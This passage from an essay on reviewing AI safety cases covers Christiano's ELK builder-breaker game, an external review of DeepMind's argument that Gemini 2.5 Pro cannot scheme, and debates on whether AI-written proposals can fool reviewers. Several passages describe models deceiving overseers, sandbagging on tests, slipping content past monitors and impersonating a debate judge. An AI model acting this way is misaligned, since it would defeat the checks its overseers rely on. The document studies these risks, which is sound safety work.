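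Finally, somebody who suspects that the system is dangerous should still be willing to grant the premise. Such a person will ask whether the evidence would have looked the same if the premise were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, for a claim *C* and evidence *E*, is

( P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*) ) / ( P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*) ).

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim. Suppose the claim is that nurses read the drug names before they confirm them. Logs showing that nurses press "confirm" are very weak evidence, because careless nurses press it too. Suppose the hospital then plants 100 wrong names and the nurses catch at least 90. If the chance of this result is 95% when nurses read the names and 1% when they don't, the measure is about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby generally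 prefer rough judgements such as "high" and "low" to invented probabilities, but the comparison works with either.

### A premise that restates safety

Consider this premise for the original assistant, the one that answered from what it had learned:

> Training has given the assistant a sound understanding of which drugs are dangerous together.

A reviewer should ask what "sound" means in this premise, which appears to state a fact about training. If it means that the assistant is hardly ever wrong about dangerous pairs, the premise only restates the safety property. The reviewer can check this by crossing out all the other premises. If the safety property still follows, the argument doesn't explain why the property holds.

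The premises of any valid argument together imply its conclusion. This argument is faulty because one premise implies the conclusion alone, and the only support for that premise is the test results that the author would cite for the conclusion anyway. Somebody who suspects that the assistant is dangerous would deny this premise because of that suspicion.

The author could replace it with two plainer statements. One is that every pair on the pharmacy's reference list was in the training data with the right label. The other is that the assistant gives the right label for every pair it was trained on, however staff phrase the question. A reviewer can then see that the second statement is doubtful, and a tester can look for phrasings that refute it.

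### The hospital's argument under attack

In the redesigned system, a nurse confirms the drug names that the model picks out, and a program looks up the pair in the pharmacists' table. The author argues that at most 7 in 100,000 answers are wrong, 2 because of the table and 5 because of wrong names. The following review is invented.

The reviewer begins by rejecting a premise. "You say nurses miss 1 wrong name in 20. When did you measure that?" The author says it was in the first week, in an exercise the staff knew about. The reviewer replies that people are careful when they know they are being watched, so the result would look much the same even if the nurses later stopped reading. The author has no answer and repeats the exercise in the sixth month, unannounced, with a program that corrects any planted name the nurses miss. They miss 30 out of 200, or 15%. Since the model picks a wrong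 name once in 1,000 questions, nurses would miss a wrong name in about 15 of every 100,000 answers. This brings the total to 17 in 100,000, above the hospital's limit of 10.

The author therefore changes the system. The screen now shows each drug's purpose beside its name, so a nurse who meant an allergy drug sees "for high blood pressure" if the name is wrong. Over the next six months, nurses miss 45 of 1,500 planted names, or 3%, which supports an upper limit of 4% with 95% confidence. Wrong names then affect at most 4 in 100,000 answers, and the total falls to 6 in 100,000, just below the 6.5 that the hospital needs to meet its yearly target with 95% probability.

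Next, the reviewer attacks a step in the argument. "You go from 'the table was correct when the pharmacists checked it' to 'the answer is correct'. Suppose the pharmacy adds a dangerous pair to its reference list on Monday, and nobody updates the table until Friday." On Tuesday, every premise is true but the answer is wrong, because the safety property refers to the reference list on the day of the answer. The author needs another premise, that the table matches the list whenever the assistant answers. To support it, a technician adds a program that compares the table with the list before each answer and sends the question to the pharmacist if they differ. Bloomfield and Rushby would call the new premise a side condition, and they note that strengthening one is a common way to repair a broken step.

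The reviewer's last attack describes a harm that the safety property permits: "A patient takes three drugs. Each pair is safe, but all three together damage the kidneys." The reviewer grants that the table is correct, the names are right and the safety property holds, since the property covers only pairs. Adding triples to the table would give the pharmacists too many lines to check, because a table of about 100,000 pairs covers about 450 drugs, which can form about 15 million triples.

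The author therefore weakens the conclusion so that the guarantee explicitly excludes harm from three or more drugs in combination, and staff can see this exclusion on the screen. The reviewer has no further objections and accepts the argument. The hospital's managers may still decide against using the assistant if most of their patients take five drugs, because the guarantee would then leave out a danger they care about.

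### Christiano's search for a failure story

Some researchers use this kind of attack to invent safety methods, not just to review them. Paul Christiano alternates between proposing a training algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it could go badly wrong. If he finds such a story, he drops or repairs the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely to come true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the method as a game between a builder and a breaker:

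1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes what the model should learn in that situation.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can ask for more detail.

The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. People watch the predicted videos and choose the plan that looks best. They might choose a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so the video still shows it. The system can predict this video only because it has, in some sense, worked out that the camera will be wrong. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as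 "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on simple scenes in which people can tell what happened, hoping that it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. The breaker points out that a reporter that says what the system has worked out about the room would do just as well in training as one that says what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers until a plan fools people, and then the second reporter wrongly says that the diamond is safe.

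The builder then suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would now make mistakes in training. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a person could think of. This reporter performs perfectly in training and still fails when the AI system finds a trick that no person would understand.

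Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows better. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, still reported a failure case for every strategy it had thought of so far, but added that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

### No failure story and a positive argument

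Christiano's standard is stricter about rare failures than an ordinary safety argument. The hospital's argument allows 6 wrong answers in 100,000, but in Christiano's game a single plausible story of failure defeats a strategy, however improbable the story is. He prefers this standard because researchers can't easily predict what future models will be like, and because they can think of one failure on paper much faster than they can find out how a model usually behaves.

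The standard is weaker in another respect. A strategy passes when nobody can think of a failure, which may be because the strategy is good or because people have run out of ideas. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. He thinks researchers might at best get some convincing arguments, along with several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. A positive argument gives reasons why the failure won't happen, so people can check those reasons again when circumstances change. If the hospital knew only that nobody had thought of a failure, it would have nothing in particular to check when it stocked a new drug.

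The two approaches work well together because a failure story is often a counterexample to a step in the argument. For example, the story about the two reporters is a counterexample to the step from "the reporter answers correctly in training" to "the reporter says what the system has worked out".

A commenter on Christiano's method complained that he couldn't tell which stories count as plausible. One story seems to fit every algorithm: the designers overlooked some circumstance, and the model learned a rule that fails there but works in all the circumstances they considered. If this story counts as plausible, no algorithm can pass. If it doesn't, Christiano must be using an unstated criterion to exclude it, and other people can't apply the method without knowing that criterion.

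Christiano answered that he often starts with this story, then asks what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination leads to disaster. As he adds details, he sometimes finds that the story is inconsistent. He once imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, then realised that this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. The story still worked if the AI used a coarser but still unfamiliar model of the world, so he kept the objection. He agreed that the method involves discretion, since nobody can fill in a billion details. He questions a story a limited number of times and then accepts that it is plausible enough.

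This answer works well for someone using the method to guide research, but less well for a review between two organisations that don't trust each other. They could disagree about whether a story is plausible enough, with no rule to settle it. Asking for details still helps, because the two sides can then argue about one particular detail, which they may be able to test.

### The Tortoise's demand

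A reviewer can also be impossible to satisfy for a purely logical reason. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, has the Tortoise consider a short argument from Euclid:

- A: If two lengths both equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third length.
- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it down as premise C. But it still doesn't accept Z, because it hasn't granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That becomes premise D, and so on. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles has written down 1,001 steps, with "several millions more to come".

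Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson that premises aren't enough and people also need rules for drawing conclusions from them. Someone who uses a rule doesn't have to add it as another premise. For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend using only two such rules, modus ponens and joining statements with "and". If both sides accept those rules at the start, the reviewer can't later ask for another premise that the rules work.

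A reviewer who attacks a step should have to describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, instead of just asking why the step follows. The Tortoise had no such case, which is how it differs from a reviewer who asks for a warrant that is missing. In the earlier example of the emergency shutdown, a report could sit unread over a weekend, so the argument needed the warrant that there are no delays between activities. With that warrant added, no such case remains.

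Evidence raises a similar regress, which logic doesn't stop. The table is correct because a second pharmacist checked it, but how does the hospital know she was careful? Perhaps her supervisor watched her, but then somebody can ask the same about the supervisor. Each question is about the world and could have a bad answer, so the reviewer isn't making the Tortoise's mistake. To end the regress, the reviewer has to accept evidence above some threshold unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

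The test needs a reasonable skeptic because a reviewer's verdict is useful only if it would have been different for a different system. Suppose that half of all proposed systems are safe, and that a reviewer approves 80% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that a system is safe rises from 50% to about 89%. A rejection from a Tortoise, who rejects every system, leaves the chance at 50%, as does an approval from a reviewer who approves every system.

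### Agreeing beforehand on what to grant

Before the reviewer sees the argument, the author and the reviewer can agree on the rules of inference, the meaning of the main terms, how much evidence a premise needs, and what counts as a failure. Neither can then change the threshold after seeing the results. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, and to turn these into fixed standards where possible.

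They can also agree on whole pieces of reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing general theories, such as what makes a set of tests sound, separately from any one safety case. Experts can then review a theory once, and many authors can use it. Barrett and colleagues add that industry committees might standardise these theories, including the kinds of evidence each one requires. An author would still have to show that the theory applies to their system.

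Cryptography has gone furthest in this direction, because many of its proofs rely on a few mathematical problems that researchers have tried to solve for decades. Even so, Goldwasser and Kalai found no standard for which assumptions count as reasonable. They worried that many new and complicated assumptions could damage the field's credibility, and proposed a way to classify them. The task is harder in AI safety, because researchers still disagree about basic premises, such as whether training tends to find the simplest model that fits the data.

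An agreement can also leave a mistake unchallenged if both sides find the same premise convenient, so it should state what would make them reconsider each premise. The hospital and its reviewer might agree to treat the pharmacy's reference list as correct until a patient is harmed by a pair that isn't on it. They might also agree that only unannounced exercises count as evidence about the nurses, in which case the author would have learned about the 15% before submitting the argument.

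## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't able to cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind and the people who reviewed the case in 2026 had agreed on very little beforehand. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, found important gaps in the argument.

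### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing and being able to use facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as which computer one is running on. DeepMind supports the first step with published research and a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The second step rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both steps hold, DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good.

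The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of four person-months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create. Some of the others had never worked on safety cases before.

The reviewers worked from published documents. Before the project began, DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim, and it could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no list of hazards from DeepMind and no description of the system that staff would use, so they had to construct their own.

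Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the others. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, examined every element, and then criticised each other's work. They recorded each objection as a defeater, labelled it with the claim it challenged, and suggested a repair where they could. The published list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted.

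The reviewers also compared the case with the rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and found seven kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example in DeepMind's case |
|---|---|
| Incomplete main claim | The model and setting are blanks ("model X", "deployment Y") |
| Mismatch between text and diagram | "Almost certainly incapable" in the text, but "could not" in the diagram |
| Either-or argument | Lacking one of the two abilities counts as enough |
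| Undefined terms | "Severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" |
| Missing warrants | No reason to think that the sub-claims cover everything |
| Unresolved defeaters | A list of doubts, without an estimate of the risk that remains |
| Evidence attached directly to claims | Test results with no explanation of why they support the claim above |

Some of these faults are mostly about presentation. The either-or argument and the missing explanation of the test results matter more because they affect how much anyone should believe the conclusion.

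### The either-or step

Suppose that someone is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%.

The either-or argument therefore turns two moderately strong results into a very strong one, but only if severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers doubt that it does. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could get the facts it needs from its prompt, and one with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough for severe harm, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. The chance that it lacks both is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the remaining doubt rises from 1% to 19%.

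DeepMind could reply that a model whose prompt describes its surroundings has situational awareness. That would defend the first step but weaken the second, because the tests mostly measured the model without such a description. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, software tools, monitors and human overseers. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

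The two judgements may not be independent either. A model that recognised the tests could fail both sets on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If all the doubt about both results came from this possibility, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability would be 90%, not 99%. DeepMind acknowledges sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that rules it out. They also point out a circularity, since sandbagging requires some situational awareness, which the tests are supposed to show the model lacks.

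### From test scores to missing abilities

The model failed eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers count these as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or is bad at using tools, even if it is situationally aware.

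The stealth tests are more varied, but the reviewers found that only two of the five gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. The reviewers treated two others as weak evidence against the claim. One of these tested whether models could sabotage people's decisions, and the models swayed the decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. However, the reviewers say this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

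DeepMind's case needs a warrant for thinking that a model that fails these tests also lacks the abilities in deployment. Without one, the evidence supports a narrower claim. The reviewers judged it moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show the abilities on these tests, and weak evidence that it lacks them in deployment. They decided not to publish numerical estimates, which they considered too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found the process useful, but not the results.

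### The comparison with employees

The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind's clarification that this was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. Much of the case therefore depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

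The reviewers give two main counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Both cases show that one approved change can do enormous damage before anybody reacts, and a saboteur might only have to make such a change look like a mistake. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses fell below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions after a trader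 hid huge bets from his managers. That is closer to scheming, although a defender could say that he was unusually good at hiding things. So the premise isn't clearly false, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy instead of the "threat modelling and examples" promised in the diagram.

They also looked for routes to severe harm that require neither ability. In one scenario, a researcher tests an AI agent in a supposedly isolated environment but leaves it with a privileged account and open internet access. Anthropic has had incidents in which test environments were online by mistake. No one has reported damage anywhere near a billion dollars from them, but they make this scenario hard to dismiss. A safety case limited to scheming could reasonably leave out such accidents, as long as its main claim was also limited to scheming.

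### What the review can and can't establish

The reviewers' paper includes no reply from DeepMind, so we don't know which findings the company accepts. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the case may have been mainly a research paper, which would make its missing hazard lists and risk targets less surprising. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

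They also wrote three counter-cases against relying on these tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about how the company works. These show that DeepMind's argument doesn't justify its conclusion as stated, but they aren't meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The reviewers say they noticed many of these problems on their first reading, before the structured work began. With a closer working relationship, they could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing material instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. The structured work still added a good deal, such as the finding that the eleven tests amounted to about three.

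### The critique from safety engineers

Safety-assurance researchers at the University of York found some of the same faults across the wider literature. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks. One of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two.

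Their larger objection is that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice. Researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but this justification fails if they leave out the techniques those industries use. In particular, engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired, instead of writing one only for its release. Feakins and colleagues also dislike proposals to split the work into parts, such as a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

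Feakins and colleagues reject two of the recommendations by Clymer and colleagues. They think turning guidelines for safety cases into fixed standards would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. They also oppose reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They say that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This doesn't settle whether a team arguing the opposite side would help with AI. The DeepMind reviewers found their counter-cases useful for identifying doubts and linking them to evidence.

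To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Below it, the argument covers two hazardous events. One is that the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding a different goal. The branch for deceptive alignment looks roughly like this:

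> Goal: the developer has controlled the hazard of deceptive alignment
>
> Strategy: argue over controls throughout the system's life
>
> Sub-goals: controls during development, at deployment, and after deployment
>
> Solutions: research results and other evidence for each sub-goal

The evidence comes from published research, including work on monitoring models for deceptive alignment. Before drawing the diagram, a developer would try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from any that remain, and record who at the company explicitly accepts what is left. For the second step, Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that lowered a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

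This structure makes it harder for a developer to overlook the months before release. But it doesn't explain why the controls work. A skeptical reviewer would ask, as with DeepMind's tests, whether a fall from 10% to 1% means that the model schemes less or that it has become better at recognising tests. The argument needs a warrant that excludes the second explanation. Feakins and colleagues offer their diagram as a basic illustration and leave parts of it for developers to fill in.

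### A trial of decision-makers' understanding

A company's managers can also approve a good safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this will become more common as managers work under time pressure and AI systems write more of the documents. In a trial published in August 2026, they tried to make it possible for other people to check the decision-maker's understanding. Two of them, including Bloomfield, had also worked on the DeepMind review.

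Four people worked on the trial for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. Some played experts who prepare the safety argument, and others played the person accountable for the decision. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work next to people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of injury and wants losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million.

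The experts add several checks to the ordinary safety case. They ask whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision, and whether it agrees with what people in other fields know. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement on four subjects:

- the safety argument
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and its consequences
- the reasons for considering this decision and not another

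The decision-maker should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 things to test. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive may rely on an engineer's understanding of some part, but has to explain why that trust is justified.

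RobotCorp first considered using DeepMind's scheming safety case as a ready-made part of its own. It didn't fit, because DeepMind had assumed oversight inside Google, and the reviewers had put the threshold for "severe harm" at $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The team therefore narrowed the proposal from general use of the model to a coding agent for product developers, and added safeguards to the design. Even then, it couldn't justify deployment, so it turned to the less critical decision of whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence that might support deployment later.

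The comparison with other fields was particularly useful. British government guidance on insider threats led the team to notice that its argument didn't cover the risks that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious person access company data. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit that they didn't fully understand an argument they had helped write.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method works and that it drove the engineering. The evidence for the second point is better than for the first. The team wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial can't show that a person who passes understands the case. The trial also had no second team using ordinary methods. Such a team might have narrowed the proposal too after reading the criticisms of DeepMind's argument. Because RobotCorp was fictional, the team had little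 real evidence about its safeguards, so it didn't estimate the remaining risk.

The team also sketched how the method would apply to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evidence for that argument is mostly indirect and theoretical, so a decision-maker would have to understand the theories as well as the test results.

### Who writes safety cases in late 2026

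Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic also publishes risk reports about particular models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed two of these reports, in October 2025 and March 2026. The DeepMind reviewers call METR's reviews the closest work to their own that they know of, and say that they had less contact with the developer than METR did.

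OpenAI adopted the idea for training in September 2026 and now thinks that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarises the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

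OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends this to the rest of a model's life. The company now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. This answers part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because the argument begins during training. The dissenting report resembles the counter-cases in the DeepMind review, although its author works for the company training the model.

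The September guidelines give auditors enough access to check a safety case, and commit OpenAI to publishing the results of its investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors have far more access than the DeepMind reviewers had, but testing a safeguard isn't the same as reviewing the whole argument for safety. An assessor could find that a monitor works well without asking whether the main claim is too broad.

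Customers get less. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't supply safety cases that a company like RobotCorp could build into its own.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework each year describing how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026).

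A framework covers a company's models in general, so a company can meet this requirement without publishing a safety case for any of them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring safety cases. It asks signatories to give regulators a report on each covered model that justifies why its systemic risks are acceptable, but the report doesn't have to take the form of a safety case.

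In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework explaining how its practices fit both the California law and the EU code. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released. For the risk that a model might get around oversight, it also assesses some models that only its staff use. DeepMind's scheming case was about this kind of internal use.

Buhl and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. Other industries have long worked this way. Britain's offshore oil and gas operators, for example, have had to produce safety cases under regulations dating from 1992. OpenAI has called for mandatory national AI safety rules in the United States and supported two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

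## Can an argument convince a skeptic and still be wrong?

An auditor can follow every rule of a good review and still approve an argument that is wrong. Everyone may have accepted a false premise, the argument's terms may not match the things they stand for, or everyone may have missed a mistake. Cryptography and aviation have had all three failures, despite having far more practice than AI safety.

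### A premise that survived for eleven years

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its security depended on the premise that a certain problem about elliptic curves is too hard to solve. This premise was reasonable by most standards, since anyone who solved the problem could have refuted it and cryptographers had studied it since 2011. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE under consideration as a future standard. Later that month, Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, describing an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997, so the mathematics needed to refute the premise was available before anyone proposed SIKE.

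If nobody has broken a scheme in ten years, the strength of that evidence depends on who has been trying, and AI models are now trying too. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, a post on a cryptography blog, discusses a result against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely won't. According to the post, Anthropic seems to have simply told its AI to find results and kept it working until it did, and didn't use a large team of specialists to guide it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), both companies reported finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, though they named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

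### Correct software and a faulty sensor

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft accident has happened because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis behind them.

The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying with its nose too high. In the software, "too high" meant that one sensor gave a high reading. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, that reading was wrong, and the software kept pushing down the nose of an aircraft that wasn't in danger of stalling. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. A proof that the software met its specification could have been correct and still not have prevented the crashes.

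Cryptographers can make the same kind of mistake. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering a series of challenges. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains that this requires an honest verifier who chooses good challenges, which is impractical for a blockchain, where thousands of computers may have to check the same statement. Developers therefore often let the prover calculate the challenges with a hash function. The usual security proofs treat the function's output as random, although it isn't. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a cheating prover can exploit this difference in one well-known protocol. Whichever hash function the developers choose, the prover can construct a program that computes that function, and then "prove" a false result about the program.

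### Mistakes that reviewers missed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have found this danger.

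The Nimrod safety case had formally passed a review, but hardly anyone had tried to find fault with it. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

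Careful experts miss mistakes too. In 1994, Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, along with a security proof. Industry standards adopted it, and cryptographers widely believed that the proof covered attackers who can ask for decryptions of other messages. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup showed that it didn't. Other researchers soon gave a different proof that the version in common use was secure against such attackers, given the usual assumptions. An argument can therefore be seriously flawed and still have a true conclusion, but people had trusted this conclusion for seven years without a valid proof.

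### Are convincing failures easier to write?

Training an AI system to write safety proposals that reviewers approve could produce flaws that escape notice, because the training rewards any proposal that reviewers accept. Researchers argued about this in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. Leike proposed building an AI system just good enough to help with alignment research, then using it to find better methods. The plan depends on people being able to recognise good proposals.

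John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, he expects only an exponentially small share to be sound, because a sound document must also meet a further, complicated requirement.

Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picks a promising document at random will be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries. If an expert studies each document for five years, perhaps only 2¹⁵⁰ will still look promising. But that leaves 2⁵⁰ promising documents, more than a quadrillion, for every correct one. Stricter selection for how promising a document looks can't close this gap, so something else has to steer the system towards correct documents.

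Paul Christiano replied that the same counting argument applies to people. It implies that almost anything a person writes to look like good alignment work will be persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thinks we can estimate the danger better by imagining that we delegate the work to sociopathic people. He agreed that if the evaluation is short, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. But if it is long, and equally well-informed critics point out holes, he expects doing good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer fairly quickly.

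Wentworth answered that people can observe their own thinking as they write a proposal, so they can trust the process and not just the result. They can also learn to show their reasoning to others. But an AI system may think so differently from people that producing a fake line of reasoning for them to read is easier than following a real one.

By the end, Christiano and Wentworth agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether the reviewers' quality matters. Christiano thought it was decisive. Wentworth thought that evaluating proposals isn't easier than producing them until the reviewers are nearly perfect. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess was still that their views differ because Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy.

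Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about what cryptography shows. One argued that it is easier to recognise a good encryption method than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to find one. Another replied that designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good method, and that nobody can still prove AES secure.

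SIKE and OAEP partly support both sides. Experts could check the attack on SIKE soon after it appeared, but they had missed it for eleven years. A flaw is much easier to recognise once somebody has pointed it out. Christiano's view therefore seems right when there are critics who can find the flaws, and Wentworth's worry is more serious when there aren't. Google DeepMind's debate experiments fit this pattern, since a model trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge while its accuracy fell.

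In the comments, Leike thought it unlikely that people without AI help could reject every bad proposal. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

### How well people and models judge safety research

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, published in August, with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

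Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55. If each pair counts once, someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, so the best of several models could do this by luck. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of these models can judge safety proposals. They are also weak evidence that newer models have become worse at it, because scores on so few pairs vary by several points by chance. People's estimated score is 77%, which means they would disagree with the experts on about 21 pairs. This suggests that the right choice is often unclear.

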